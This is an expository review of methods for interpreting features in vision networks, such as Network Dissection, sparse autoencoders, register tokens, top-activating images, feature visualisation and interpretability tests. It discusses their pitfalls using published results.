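Even a reliable measure of clumping would not identify what the neuron detects. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) proposed an automatic way to match activation maps to named concepts. They combined several collections of labelled pictures, covering 1,197 concepts that range from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most labels mark exactly which pixels belong to the concept.

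For each neuron in a convolutional network, Zhou and colleagues found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. They enlarged each activation map to the size of its picture and kept the area above that level. They then compared this area with the area labelled as the concept, using the *intersection over union*:

*IoU = area in both / area in at least one*

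"Network Dissection" scored how well each neuron matched a labeled concept by dividing the area where the neuron's strong activations overlapped the concept by the total area the two covered. Both areas were summed over all relevant images before dividing. Scores ranged from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. A neuron counted as a detector if its best score was above 0.04, and it took the name of the concept with that score. The paper used this method to label entire networks and to compare a layer's own neurons with randomly rotated directions, which matched fewer concepts.

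The cut-off of 0.04 can be impossible to reach for common concepts. For example, every pixel in the dataset has one of eleven colour labels. Suppose one colour covers 12.5% of the total area and a neuron fires only on that colour. Its thresholded maps cover only about 0.5% of the area, so its score can be at most about 0.5/12.5 = 0.04, and the neuron fails the test. A neuron also scores badly if its concept is missing from the list, a source of false negatives that Zhou and colleagues mention.

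With loops, it is also unclear which pixels should count as the loop. Suppose a convolutional layer applies the ring template from earlier, with eight positive weights around a negative one, at every position. Given a ring of the right size, the neuron fires only at the dark centre. It detects that ring perfectly, but its overlap is zero with the lit pixels and 1/9 with the whole 3 × 3 square. A neuron that only adds up nearby ink would fire on and around the stroke and could easily score higher.

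Several descriptions can also fit the same map. For one neuron in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, the best-scoring concept was "chequered", while people who looked at the images that activated it most strongly called it a window detector. Many windows are chequered, so the map fits both descriptions.

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) found that two sparse autoencoder features in a vision transformer can fire on nearly the same pictures and in the same regions, even when one represents the presence of a pattern and the other its density. To tell such features apart, they raised or lowered one feature's activation in the patches where it was strongest. A decoder network then turned the altered activations back into a picture to make the change visible.

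In one test of whether the altered pictures are useful, a language model predicted which of two similar images activates a feature more. Guessing would be right half the time. On bird photographs, for features from DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels, the language model was right 66.3% of the time when given the feature's strongest images and their activation maps. Adding the altered pictures raised this to 68.2%. Adding images on which the feature was weak instead raised it to 73.0%, and adding both raised it to 74.8%. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the altered pictures slightly lowered accuracy for the same transformer.

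Knowing where a feature does not activate was therefore more useful than seeing the effect of changing it. These results apply mainly to features on the main object, because Gu and colleagues excluded features with more than 20% of their activation in the background.

### Where a feature fires and what makes it fire

The overlap score is useful only if a neuron fires at or near the thing it detects. This is roughly true in a convolutional network, because each activation depends only on the part of the picture in its receptive field. A vision transformer, by contrast, keeps a vector (a list of several hundred numbers) for each patch of the picture. In every layer, an attention step adds to each vector a weighted average of information from all the patches. After a few layers, the vector for a patch of bare floor can contain information about a face on the other side of the picture.

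Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a CLIP feature they call "despair" that activates most strongly on a patch of floor in the background. They traced the activation back to a heap of spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They report that the feature fires only when spilled pills and a frowning face appear together. Someone who had only the activation map would probably call it a floor feature or discard it as noise.

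The tracing divides up the feature's activation at one patch. It works backwards through the autoencoder and then the transformer, layer by layer, assigning a share of the activation to each number that contributed, until every patch of the input picture has a share. Han and colleagues call the resulting map the feature's *effective receptive field*. They used AttnLRP, a version of this method designed for attention, and compared it with three other ways of assigning shares.

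The researchers checked the results with an insertion test. They started with a blank picture, added patches of the original in order of importance, and measured how quickly the feature's activation recovered. If the tracing is right, the patches it ranks highest should restore the activation sooner than the patches where the feature was strongest. The patches ranked highest by tracing did so by a wide margin across the layers, and AttnLRP did better than the three alternatives. Tracing gave a modest improvement even for features that fire in the expected place.

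Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and marked those whose strongest patches did not match the traced region. They marked few features before layer 9, all of them active only on the *class token*, an extra vector that belongs to no patch and collects information about the whole picture. The share of marked features then rose to a peak of about 14% at layer 22, near the end of the network. Many of these late features had abstract or composite meanings, such as "three" or "knight in armour".

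The 14% figure is a rough estimate. With 100 features, sampling error alone gives a range of about 9% to 22%, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that the judgements were subjective. The first 100 features may also be atypical, because the type of autoencoder they used trains its first features to work without the rest, which tends to make them broad. The figure also measures mismatch between map and cause rather than spread. It would include a feature with one compact peak in the wrong place but not a neuron that fires on every picket of a fence.

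The insertion test is good evidence about which patches matter, but not about what the feature represents. For example, it can show that the pills drive the "despair" feature, but that feature might represent a medical emergency instead. Telling these apart would require pictures with pills alone, a frown alone, and both in a cheerful or clinical setting. The test also uses mostly blank pictures, which are unlike anything in the training data, so some of the recovery could depend on how the network handles blank areas.

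### Stray patches in the background

Some features may peak in the background because large vision transformers store information there. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports bright spots at seemingly random places in the maps of several transformers. In the largest version of DINOv2, a predecessor of DINOv3, the spots came from about 2% of patches, whose vectors were roughly ten times longer than those of other patches. These patches mostly lay in uniform areas, where a patch contains little information that its neighbours lack.

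Darcet and colleagues then trained simple linear classifiers on single patches to test what information they held. The classifiers identified a patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary patch, but only 22.8% of the time from a stray patch. Stray patches were also worse for reconstructing their own pixels, but they were better for classifying the whole picture. In a dataset of aircraft, the classifiers identified the model of aircraft with 79.1% accuracy from one stray patch, compared with 17.1% from an ordinary patch. The network had apparently discarded the local content of the stray patches and used the space for information about the whole picture.

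A direction for "aircraft" could fire on a few patches of empty sky. The map would look like noise and barely overlap the plane's outline, even though the direction carries exactly the information its name suggests.

Darcet and colleagues solved the problem by training new models with a few extra vectors, called *registers*, that don't correspond to any part of the picture. The long vectors disappeared from the patches and the maps became smoother. Adding registers to DINOv2 raised the score of a method that finds objects from such maps from 35.3% to 55.4% on one benchmark. Adding them to OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, lowered the method's score slightly.

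Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, identified the neurons responsible. In one OpenCLIP model, fewer than ten neurons in a layer were consistently very active on the stray patches, and the activation maps shown in the paper matched the positions of those patches almost perfectly. To test whether such neurons cause the long vectors, the researchers copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch they chose and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The long vector moved to the chosen patch, and they could also arrange the stray patches in the shape of a heart. The same operation on random neurons had little effect.

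Setting these neurons to zero everywhere lowered the model's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%. Moving their activations to an extra vector outside the picture did not change accuracy. So the network depends on this group of neurons, but not on where in the picture they fire. Their function is easy to describe, but it isn't a property of the picture, so the group does not represent a meaningful feature in the sense used here. The heart shape that can appear in their activation map is not evidence that they detect hearts.

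*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) attributes the stray patches in activation maps to "lazy aggregation", in which the network uses irrelevant background patches as a shortcut for representing the picture's overall meaning. It can do this because training gives it only coarse information about the whole picture, and attention connects every patch to every other. The paper proposes controlling which patches contribute to the class token.

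Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, looked for an earlier cause by following the patches through the layers of DINOv2-L. Patches that later became stray began to take an unusually large share of their input from the class token around layers 13 to 15, and their vectors grew sharply around layer 17. The class token did not begin to draw heavily on them until around layers 18 to 20.

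The order alone doesn't prove that one step causes the next, so Ma and colleagues limited how much any patch could receive from the class token. The average length of the stray vectors fell from 523 to 354 with a limit of 0.3, to 173 with a limit of 0.1, and to 124 when they blocked the connection entirely. Vectors of ordinary background patches shortened only from 54 to 49. Direct input from the class token is therefore a major cause, but the remaining stray vectors were still more than twice as long as ordinary ones, so something else must contribute.

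The pattern varies between models. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) confirmed most of the original findings for the largest DINOv2 and found long stray vectors in some much smaller models too. The long vectors behaved differently in two transformers that process the picture at several scales. In Swin, they formed clusters that followed meaningful regions. In PVT, a classifier could predict their position with 100% accuracy, which would happen if they always occurred in the same place.

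Baxevanakis and colleagues also distinguish between patches with long vectors and patches that only receive a lot of attention from the class token. In DINOv2-L, they found strong spots in the attention map without equally long vectors. This may be because they measured vector length after the last layer, where it drops sharply in this model. Ma and colleagues measured it one layer earlier because of this drop. A researcher who checks only the output could therefore overlook stray patches that were present just before it.

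Model size matters when interpreting *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026), in which Varma, Rufail and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the longest 2.37% of patch vectors in a small DINOv2 model. They found features for texture and background rather than for the whole picture. Removing the five most active of these changed the network's output by only 0.31%, compared with 48.17% for features from the registers of a similar model.

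But Darcet et al. and Baxevanakis et al. found no stray patches in the small DINOv2. Its longest 2.37% of vectors may just be the upper end of an ordinary range, in which case the texture features are weak evidence about stray patches in larger models. It is also hard to attribute the large effect of the registers to particular features, since removing the five least active features had almost the same effect, 47.05%. Varma et al. conclude that the drop depends mainly on how much of the register system they disrupted.

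Stray patches could account for some of the mismatches that Han and colleagues found in a large OpenCLIP model, since Darcet and colleagues had found such patches in OpenCLIP models of that size. One could test this by moving the stray activations to an extra vector outside the picture, as Jiang and colleagues did, and recording the "despair" feature again. If its peak moved from the floor to the extra vector, the floor was only a place to store those activations. Otherwise, the mismatch would need another explanation.

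### Features for position

Compact maps can be equally misleading. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) hand-labelled about 6,600 sparse autoencoder features, 200 from each layer of three vision transformers. Some are position detectors, which fire on a particular row, column or patch of the grid whatever the picture contains. A transformer can have such features because it adds position information to every patch before the first layer.

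The inner column in the 4 × 4 example could come from a bar detector applied to an upright bar or from a position detector for the second column. Both would produce the same map, with a Moran's I of 0.22. To tell them apart, a researcher can average a feature's maps over many pictures. Bars occur in different places, so a bar detector's average map becomes blurred, while a position detector's average keeps its sharp column. This works less well on centred digits, because their upright strokes also tend to occur in the same columns. For these digits, it would be better to move the stroke and see whether the activation moves with it.

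In the early layers, the position detectors' average maps showed sharp rows, columns and single patches. The maps became more diffuse in deeper layers, probably because attention mixes information from different places. Together, the detectors covered the whole grid. Other features build on these detectors. Kim and colleagues traced one that fires on the left side of objects and found that several position detectors contributed to it. This feature's map depends on both the object and its surroundings, so neither "object" nor "left" would be an accurate name.

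Dividing an image into patches can also break up the map of a well-defined feature. A first-layer feature for L-shaped corners fires when a corner fits inside one patch but not when it is split across several. In an image with many identical corners, the feature's map would be bright at some and dark at others, depending only on where the grid lines fall.

In the middle layers, Kim and colleagues found features that took a lot of effort to interpret, such as one for the space between two objects and others for geometric points like the vanishing point of a perspective view. The activation map of such a feature can be bright only on what looks like empty background. A person can state the property, but only after considering how the bright area relates to objects outside it.

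### Training features to have smooth maps

Sparse autoencoder features often have maps with holes in them, or cover only part of an object while other features cover the rest. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, partly blame the training objective. A standard autoencoder handles each patch separately, and its loss adds up the reconstruction error and the cost of active features patch by patch. Let *H* be the table of patch vectors, *Z* the table of feature activations, *D* the dictionary of directions and *P* any reordering of the patches. Then

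*L(PZ, D; PH) = L(Z, D; H)*

Shuffling the patches doesn't change the loss, much as shuffling the pixels doesn't change a fully connected network's accuracy. The objective doesn't favor a feature that covers a whole object over one that covers the same number of scattered patches.

The patch vectors depend on the picture's layout. Mencattini and colleagues found that in DINOv2, a patch's neighbours predict its vector better than an equal number of patches from random places in the same picture. They measured this without training an autoencoder, so it is evidence of smoothness in the network itself. But the result applies to whole vectors, and an individual feature could still be scattered.

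Their new autoencoder divides its features into a smooth group and a local group. For each smooth feature with activation *sᵢ* at patch *i*, the loss includes a penalty proportional to

*Σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)²*

where the sum runs over neighbouring patches. The local features have the opposite penalty, which is lower when neighbours differ, so that they can represent edges and small objects.

For a map of ones and zeros, the smoothness penalty counts the neighbouring pairs that contain a one and a zero. If only side-by-side cells count as neighbours, the table above gives a penalty of 16 for both the ring and the broken ring, and 12 for the solid block, where the feature also fires in the hole. Mencattini and colleagues use a wider neighbourhood, up to two steps away, but filling the ring still lowers the penalty. A feature that traces the outline of a loop would have to belong to the local group or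 incur a higher penalty.

To measure the results, they defined *region coherence* using pictures in which people had outlined objects and areas such as sky or floor. For two patches at distance *δ*, they computed how similar their feature activations were, and then compared pairs within one region with pairs from different regions:

*coherence = 100 × average over δ of [similarity within regions − similarity between regions]*

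Comparing pairs of patches at the same distance matters because those in the same region are usually closer together than those in different regions. Unlike Moran's I, this measure uses the objects' locations, so a map does not score well just for being evenly smooth.

They also measured how well individual features matched labelled concepts. For each concept, they took the feature with the best F1 score, which is high only if the feature fires on most instances of the concept and on little else. They divided that score by the F1 score of a linear classifier trained to detect the same concept from the same vectors.

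With 16 active features per patch in the most common type of autoencoder, the spatial version raised region coherence from 15.5 to 25.9 and the concept score from 57.5 to 65.4. But its reconstruction was much less accurate, reproducing 52.4% of the variation in DINOv2's vectors, down from 70.4%. Most of this loss was in fine detail that changes from patch to patch. This is a drawback for studying bars and loops, because thin strokes and narrow gaps are details of this kind.

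Part of the improvement in concept scores may come from lower accuracy rather than from smoothness. Mencattini and colleagues also report results for other numbers of active features. A standard autoencoder with 8 active features and a spatial one with 64 both reproduced 61.1% of the variation. The standard one had a concept score of 58.0 and the spatial one 61.0. At equal accuracy, the spatial version's lead was 3 points instead of 8, and it needed eight times as many active features.

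Mencattini and colleagues reject reconstruction as the main criterion because a dictionary can reconstruct activations well with directions that mix several concepts. This is a reasonable argument for judging an autoencoder by its concepts, but a claim about what the network represents also depends on how much of the network's activity the autoencoder captures. The spatial version leaves out nearly half of the variation.

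Smooth maps from such a method are not, on their own, evidence that the network's features are smooth, because the training rewarded smoothness. The final version also computes the smooth features at each patch from the neighbouring patches, without using the patch's own vector. Such a feature will often fill a hole in an object even if the network's own activation has a hole there.

An experiment with different penalty strengths shows how far smoothness and meaning can separate. Each row gives the median change when Mencattini and colleagues increased the penalty in a simpler version of their autoencoder:

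| Penalty strength | Region coherence | Concept score | Variation reproduced (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.001 | +2.5 | +6.5 | −5.5 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | +0.1 | +6.8 | −25.9 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | +16.0 | −43.1 | −27.9 |

Coherence rose most at the step where the features stopped matching concepts. A researcher who used coherence to choose the penalty would have picked the worst of these autoencoders.

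The concept scores are better evidence, because the human-drawn outlines played no part in training the autoencoder. The scores still favour features that cover whole regions, since the outlines mark whole regions. Mencattini and colleagues also had a language model rate the maps, without labels showing which method had produced each one, and the spatial version scored higher. But the instructions were to give diffuse or scattered maps low ratings, so the ratings partly measured smoothness again. A feature for the space between objects, or one that stores the picture's class in a patch of sky, would score poorly on both tests.

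They also tested the method on artificial data with known features, where it recovered the features better in 288 of 300 settings. Those features were a mixture of broad areas spanning neighbouring patches and small local spots, so the test shows that the method helps when many of the true features are smooth. Repeating the test with true features scattered over distant patches would show whether the method recovers them or replaces them with smooth ones.

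One could run a similar control on a real network by shuffling the patch vectors of each picture, using a new random order each time, and training the spatial autoencoder on the result. Any smoothness in its maps on the shuffled grid could come only from the method. The extra smoothness of the maps from unshuffled pictures would then be a fairer estimate of what the network contributes.

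## Evidence from the images that activate a neuron most

To find out what a neuron detects, researchers usually run thousands of images through the network, pick the ten or so that activate the neuron most, and look for what they have in common. Many claims that a neuron detects strokes or loops begin this way. The method needs no labels and takes little time. Its weakness is that the top images nearly always have something in common, even for random directions in activation space.

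### Neurons and random directions on MNIST

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, demonstrated this with a convolutional network trained on MNIST. Let *φ(x)* be the list of a layer's activations for an image *x*, and let *I* be the test images, which the network had not seen in training. The top image for neuron *i* is

*x′ = argmax ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩*, over all *x* in *I*

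where *eᵢ* is a list with a 1 in position *i* and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the activation of neuron *i*, so the formula finds the image with the highest activation. Replacing *eᵢ* with a list of random numbers, *v*, finds the image that most activates a random direction. Szegedy and colleagues displayed the top images for several neurons and several random directions in rows, and gave each row a label.

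The researchers labelled one neuron "lower round stroke", because its top images were 0s, 5s and 6s, and another "diagonal straight stroke". They found equally good labels for the random directions, including "lower left loop" and "right, upper round stroke". They repeated the comparison on AlexNet with photographs, and the rows of images again looked meaningful for both neurons and random directions. They concluded that the meaning probably lies in the layer's whole space of activations rather than in its individual neurons.

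The top images for "lower left loop" were all 2s. Many people write a 2 with a small loop at the lower left, where the curve turns into the base. A direction that detects loops in that place would respond to these images, but so would one that detects looped 2s, or 2s in general. Distinguishing these possibilities would require the direction's activations on 2s without a loop and on other digits with a loop in the same place, such as some 6s. The ten images shown are only those with the highest activations, from a test set with about a thousand images of each digit.

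The rows for the neurons labelled "diagonal straight stroke" and "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke" also contained mostly 2s. So three rows of mostly 2s received three different labels, all of which describe a 2. The 2s may differ in style from row to row, but anyone asked what ten 2s have in common will find an answer, and the procedure does not check that answer.

Rows like these can arise even if the layer has no features for strokes or loops. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and the activations for each digit form a tight cluster, with the ten clusters evenly spaced around a circle. Neighbouring clusters are 36° apart, so any direction is within 18° of one of them, and the top images come from that cluster. If the direction points almost exactly between the 2s and the 3s, the row contains both. One of the random directions did have a row of 2s and 3s, and its label, "right,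 upper round stroke", describes a shape that both digits share. The example requires only that the network separates the digits, which it is trained to do.

The experiment's result could mean that neurons are no more meaningful than random directions, as Szegedy and colleagues thought, or that top images are too weak a test to show the difference.

### Rotating the layer's axes

Zhou and colleagues tested these explanations with their overlap score, which compares a neuron's strong activations with labelled areas across a whole dataset. They used the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They multiplied the layer's activations *f(x)* by a random rotation matrix *Q* to get 256 new directions, each a weighted mixture of all the neurons. If neurons are no better than random directions, the new directions should match about as many different concepts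 as the neurons did.

The fully rotated directions matched 80% fewer concepts than the original neurons did. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. Zhou and colleagues also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and found a clear drop in both.

The rotation does not remove any information. If the rest of the network computes *g* from the layer's activations, then a modified network can undo the rotation first and give exactly the same answers:

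*g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x))*

A network can also learn to use the rotated activations directly. When the researchers retrained the later layers from scratch, accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotated activations and 51.9% with the original ones. So the number of concepts that match single neurons can change greatly with almost no change in the network's accuracy.

A made-up case shows how this result and that of Szegedy and colleagues can both be true. Suppose neuron A fires only on dogs and neuron B only on wheels. Across a thousand dog pictures, A's activations are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and across a thousand wheel pictures, B's are spread evenly from 0 to 8. The direction A + B mixes the two, but its top 200 images are all dogs because no wheel scores above 8. Of the 1,100 images that score above 4, 500 are wheels. Someone who looked only at the top ten images would call A + B a dog detector,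 while a measure that covers the whole dataset would show that it matches dogs poorly.

Zhou and colleagues found that for some concepts, such as heads, the top images of the best rotated direction looked highly consistent, but the direction's overlap score over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best neuron. How coherent the top images look also depends on the dataset. With only ten digits, almost any selection will look coherent, while a selection of scenes can be mixed in far more ways.

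The rotation test counts distinct concepts, so the 80% drop does not mean that 80% of the directions stopped matching any concept. The test also compares neurons only with random directions, so it doesn't show whether carefully chosen directions would do better than either.

Neurons probably have an advantage because functions like ReLU act on each one separately, which makes the neurons' axes different from all others. But the advantage depends on how the network was trained. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activations during training, considerably reduced the number of concepts that Zhou and colleagues could match to neurons, although the network's accuracy rose slightly. They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes as it learns.

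### Whole-digit templates in small networks

A sparse autoencoder searches for directions that are neither single neurons nor random. *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of notes from the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, describes an attempt to find such directions in small MNIST classifiers. The team asked readers to treat the notes like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. The classifiers were fully connected networks with one to three hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons each.

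The team tried several algorithms and many settings. The resulting features often looked interpretable, and most corresponded to a whole digit. A digit often had several features, each for a different way of writing it. The team found no features for parts of digits, such as edges, lines or loops at different positions, though they had thought they might, and they would expect such features in the early layers of a convolutional network.

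Whole-digit templates would be a sensible strategy for a digit classifier with a small hidden layer. A classifier without a hidden layer has only one template per digit, so separate templates for a 7 with a crossbar and a 7 without one would be a natural improvement. Because each image contains only one digit, few templates are active at once, and a small layer can store many of them in overlapping directions with little interference.

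But the researchers doubted whether these were features of the network, because an autoencoder could produce the same result by grouping similar images. If the network used 40 features, for example, the reconstruction error should fall quickly as the dictionary grows to 40 and then level off. They had hoped to see such an "elbow" but found none. To make the error small, they needed either about as many features as there were images in the dataset or many active features per image.

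Clustering could explain both observations. If only one feature is active for each image, the autoencoder in effect sorts the images into groups. Smaller groups fit their images more closely, so the error falls gradually as the groups shrink, until nearly every image has its own group.

The best evidence that the features were real was their effect on the output, such as a feature for 0 raising the network's score for 0, but clusters would pass this test too. The last layer computes weighted sums, so its scores for the average of several activations equal the average of their individual scores. The average activation of any group of correctly classified 0s therefore scores highest for 0, whether or not the network represents that group as a distinct feature. A better test would be to remove one template and check whether this harms the classification of only the digits written in that style.

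The absence of loops and lines is also hard to interpret. The eigenvectors that Pearce and colleagues computed for bilinear MNIST networks included parts of digits, such as the stroke across the top of a 5. The results don't conflict, because those networks had a different kind of hidden layer and an eigenvector is not the same thing as an autoencoder feature. However, the eigenvectors show that MNIST classifiers can learn to use parts of digits, so a search for sparse features in one kind of network can't establish what other kinds learn.

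### Images made to excite a neuron

Instead of searching a dataset, researchers can make an image that excites a neuron. This method, called feature visualisation, usually starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the way that most increases the neuron's activation. In an early example from 2009, Erhan searched for the inputs that most excite neurons in a network trained on MNIST. The search found strokes for neurons in early layers, but as Feucht and Bau describe, neurons in late layers responded most to whole digits. Later methods add constraints that make the images look more natural.

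A synthetic image can contain a shape without the digit or object that usually accompanies it. If optimising an image to activate the "lower left loop" direction produced a loop but no 2, that would be some evidence that the direction detects loops. But the image would still show only what produces the strongest response, and the network may process it quite differently from a real image.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks to exploit this difference. They started with a neuron *F* in InceptionV1 that responds to feathers and a neuron *D* that responds to doughnuts. They then trained a small classifier *E* to output 1 for natural images and 0 for the synthetic images that occur during feature visualisation. The classifier controls two intermediate neurons, which feed a new neuron *A*:

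*B = ReLU(D − kE)*
*C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))*
*A = B + C*

where *k* is a large number. For a natural image, *E* is 1, which silences *B* and leaves *A = F*. During feature visualisation, *E* is 0, which silences *C* and leaves *A = D*. So *A* responds to feathers in real photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues used this circuit on every neuron in the last layer, and a variant of it produced pictures of the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because *E* was right 99.49% of the time. They also used a method that needed no classifier. Synthetic images usually activate neurons much more strongly than natural ones do, so the researchers added components that respond only to activations above the natural range. All 512 neurons in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy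 did not change.

These specially built networks prove that a visualisation can be misleading. To find out whether ordinary networks have a similar problem, Geirhos and colleagues examined the last layer of an unmodified InceptionV1, where each neuron's class is known. If a visualisation for "cat" shows what the network responds to in real cats, it should activate many of the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity on a scale where 0 means as similar as two photographs of different classes and 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class.

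The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the middle of the network, a "cat" visualisation resembled real cats about as little as it resembled aeroplanes or pizzas. Differences in the earliest layers might be harmless, since a drawing and a photograph of a cat also differ in texture. Differences in layers that are supposed to detect parts of objects are less likely to be harmless. However, the check covered neurons in the last layer. For early neurons, there are fewer layers in which the network could process a visualisation differently from a real image.

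Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing where a neuron's response is highest and lowest guarantees very little about its response to other images. A neuron with two input pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, is enough to show why. Compare these two weighted sums:

| Image (brightness of pixels 1 and 2) | Weights (0.9, 0.1) | Weights (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the maximum for both | 1.0 | 1.0 |
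| (0, 0), the minimum for both | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The same images maximise and minimise both neurons, so their visualisations are identical. But a picture with only the first pixel lit almost fully activates one neuron and barely activates the other. The visualisation shows the signs of the weights but not their sizes. Fixing the magnitude of the image, as Erhan did, solves the problem for a neuron that computes a weighted sum, but not for neurons in general.

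The same argument applies to top images from a dataset, since they also show only one end of a neuron's range. The proof concerns guarantees and does not show that visualisations usually mislead. Geirhos and colleagues recommend them for exploration but not for confirming a hypothesis. They add that combining synthetic images with natural ones may not be enough, because other researchers have shown that a neuron's top natural images can be manipulated too.

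### Testing whether people can predict the neuron

A label is useful if it helps someone predict how the neuron will respond to new images. Judy Borowski and colleagues tested this kind of prediction by showing participants some images that activate a neuron strongly and others that activate it weakly, then asking which of two new images activates it more. Natural example images helped participants more than synthetic ones did.

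*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used the test to compare nine networks and found that larger models and datasets did not make neurons easier to predict. The newest networks seemed harder to interpret than older ones.

Synthetic images have improved since then. *VITAL* (2025) reports that 58 participants gave its visualisations high ratings about ten times as often as those of other methods. In one task, they rated how well a visualisation matched the natural images that most activate a neuron. A good match makes the visualisation easier to understand, but it can't show that the neuron responds only to what the visualisation contains, because both kinds of image show only what activates the neuron strongly.

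People can also pass the two-choice test without understanding the neuron. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the neuron's range, which carry little information about what the neuron detects. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They could rule out an answer by noticing that it resembled the weakly activating images.

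The original study found ResNet-50 slightly easier to interpret than ViT-B/32, with 83% against 80%. But ViT-B/32 scores higher when the results are measured from the new baselines instead of from 50%.

Colin and colleagues replaced the test with two tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong answer. Participants saw a feature's synthetic image, nine natural images that activate it strongly, and maps of where it fires. They then either clicked where they thought it would fire in a new image or described the feature in words. The researchers tested sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers and analysed responses from 377 people. On the clicking task, where guessing at random would score 50, features from a transformer trained on labelled images scored 86, while those from DINOv2 scored 71.

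DINOv2's features scored lowest on both clicking and agreement between people's descriptions, yet participants were more confident about them than about any other model's features. So people can feel sure of their description of a feature even when others who see the same images describe it differently.

Features that fired in compact areas were easier to understand. This correlation is tentative because it comes from only six models, and it concerns what people can learn from a handful of examples, not whether the network has a well-defined feature. Colin and colleagues also excluded features that fired on more than 10% of patches, so their results provide little evidence about well-defined features with scattered maps, such as the picket-fence detector.

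Because human tests are expensive, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the two-choice test in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. Their program uses a model of how similar images look to people to compare each new image with the strongly and weakly activating examples. Its scores for individual neurons correlated with human results at 0.80, about as high as the noise in the human data allows. The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found no systematic difference in scores between a network's own neurons and the features of two kinds of sparse autoencoder.

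The automated test probably favours neurons that match a template over neurons that detect something more general. A neuron whose top images are ten nearly identical 2s would be easy to match by similarity. A neuron that detects loops in 0s, 6s, door handles and coiled ropes has a clear meaning, but its top images look less alike. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has no meaning, and a high score also does little to confirm the meaning someone has given it.

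In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted a stricter test from research on language models. A model wrote captions for small sections of each image. A language model then read the captions and activations for five of a feature's top images and proposed what the feature represents. The same language model, or another one, used that explanation to predict the activation in every section of five other top images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

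The random images make it harder for a feature to pass just because its top images look alike, but most of the random images will contain nothing related to the feature. For a proposed loop feature, open figures of a similar size and position would be more informative. Chiaburu and colleagues checked their score in a user study and compared it with several standard measures of how interpretable features are. The standard measures did not correlate with their score or with each other, so a good result on one measure is little evidence of a good result on another.

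### Repeating the analysis on an untrained network

Training affects even random directions in a network, so researchers can repeat the analysis on an untrained network with random weights to find out whether training matters at all. An untrained network still tends to respond similarly to similar images, so the images that activate one of its neurons most can also have something in common.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied their automated test to a ResNet-50 throughout its training. The untrained network already scored above chance, apparently because many of its neurons responded to particular colours. The average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training set, then declined for the rest of training while accuracy improved. The initial rise came mostly from later layers. The early layers did not improve at first, so at that stage the test could not distinguish what they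 had learned from what random weights provide.

Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that scores decline later in training because the network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, and then replaces them with more complex ones that are harder for people to recognise. If so, some neurons in the finished network score worse because they have learned more complex features, and their lower scores could be mistaken for evidence that they represent nothing meaningful.

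Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, used the same control to study whether networks represent the number of dots in a picture. They compared an untrained AlexNet with one trained on ImageNet, which has no labels for numbers. Both had neurons that responded most to a particular number of dots, and the untrained network had slightly more of them. A simple classifier trained on either network's activations also did well at picking the picture with more dots.

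The trained and untrained networks differed on a harder task. Cho and colleagues showed them pairs of pictures with black and white dots and trained a classifier to pick, from their activations, the picture with the higher proportion of white dots. In the difficult cases, that picture had fewer white dots in total. The classifier did better than chance on these cases with the trained network's activations, but the untrained network's activations were useless.

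*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared untrained versions of 79 network designs with trained networks, using human judgements of how similar objects are. The untrained networks predicted these judgements only slightly better than chance:

| Measurement | Untrained | Trained | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of neurons tuned to a number of dots (Cho and colleagues) | 7.7% | 5.7% | |
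| Picking the picture with more dots (Cho and colleagues) | 84.5% | 85.4% | 50% |
| Picking the higher proportion of white dots when the count of white dots misleads (Cho and colleagues) | 49.9% | 60.6% | 50% |
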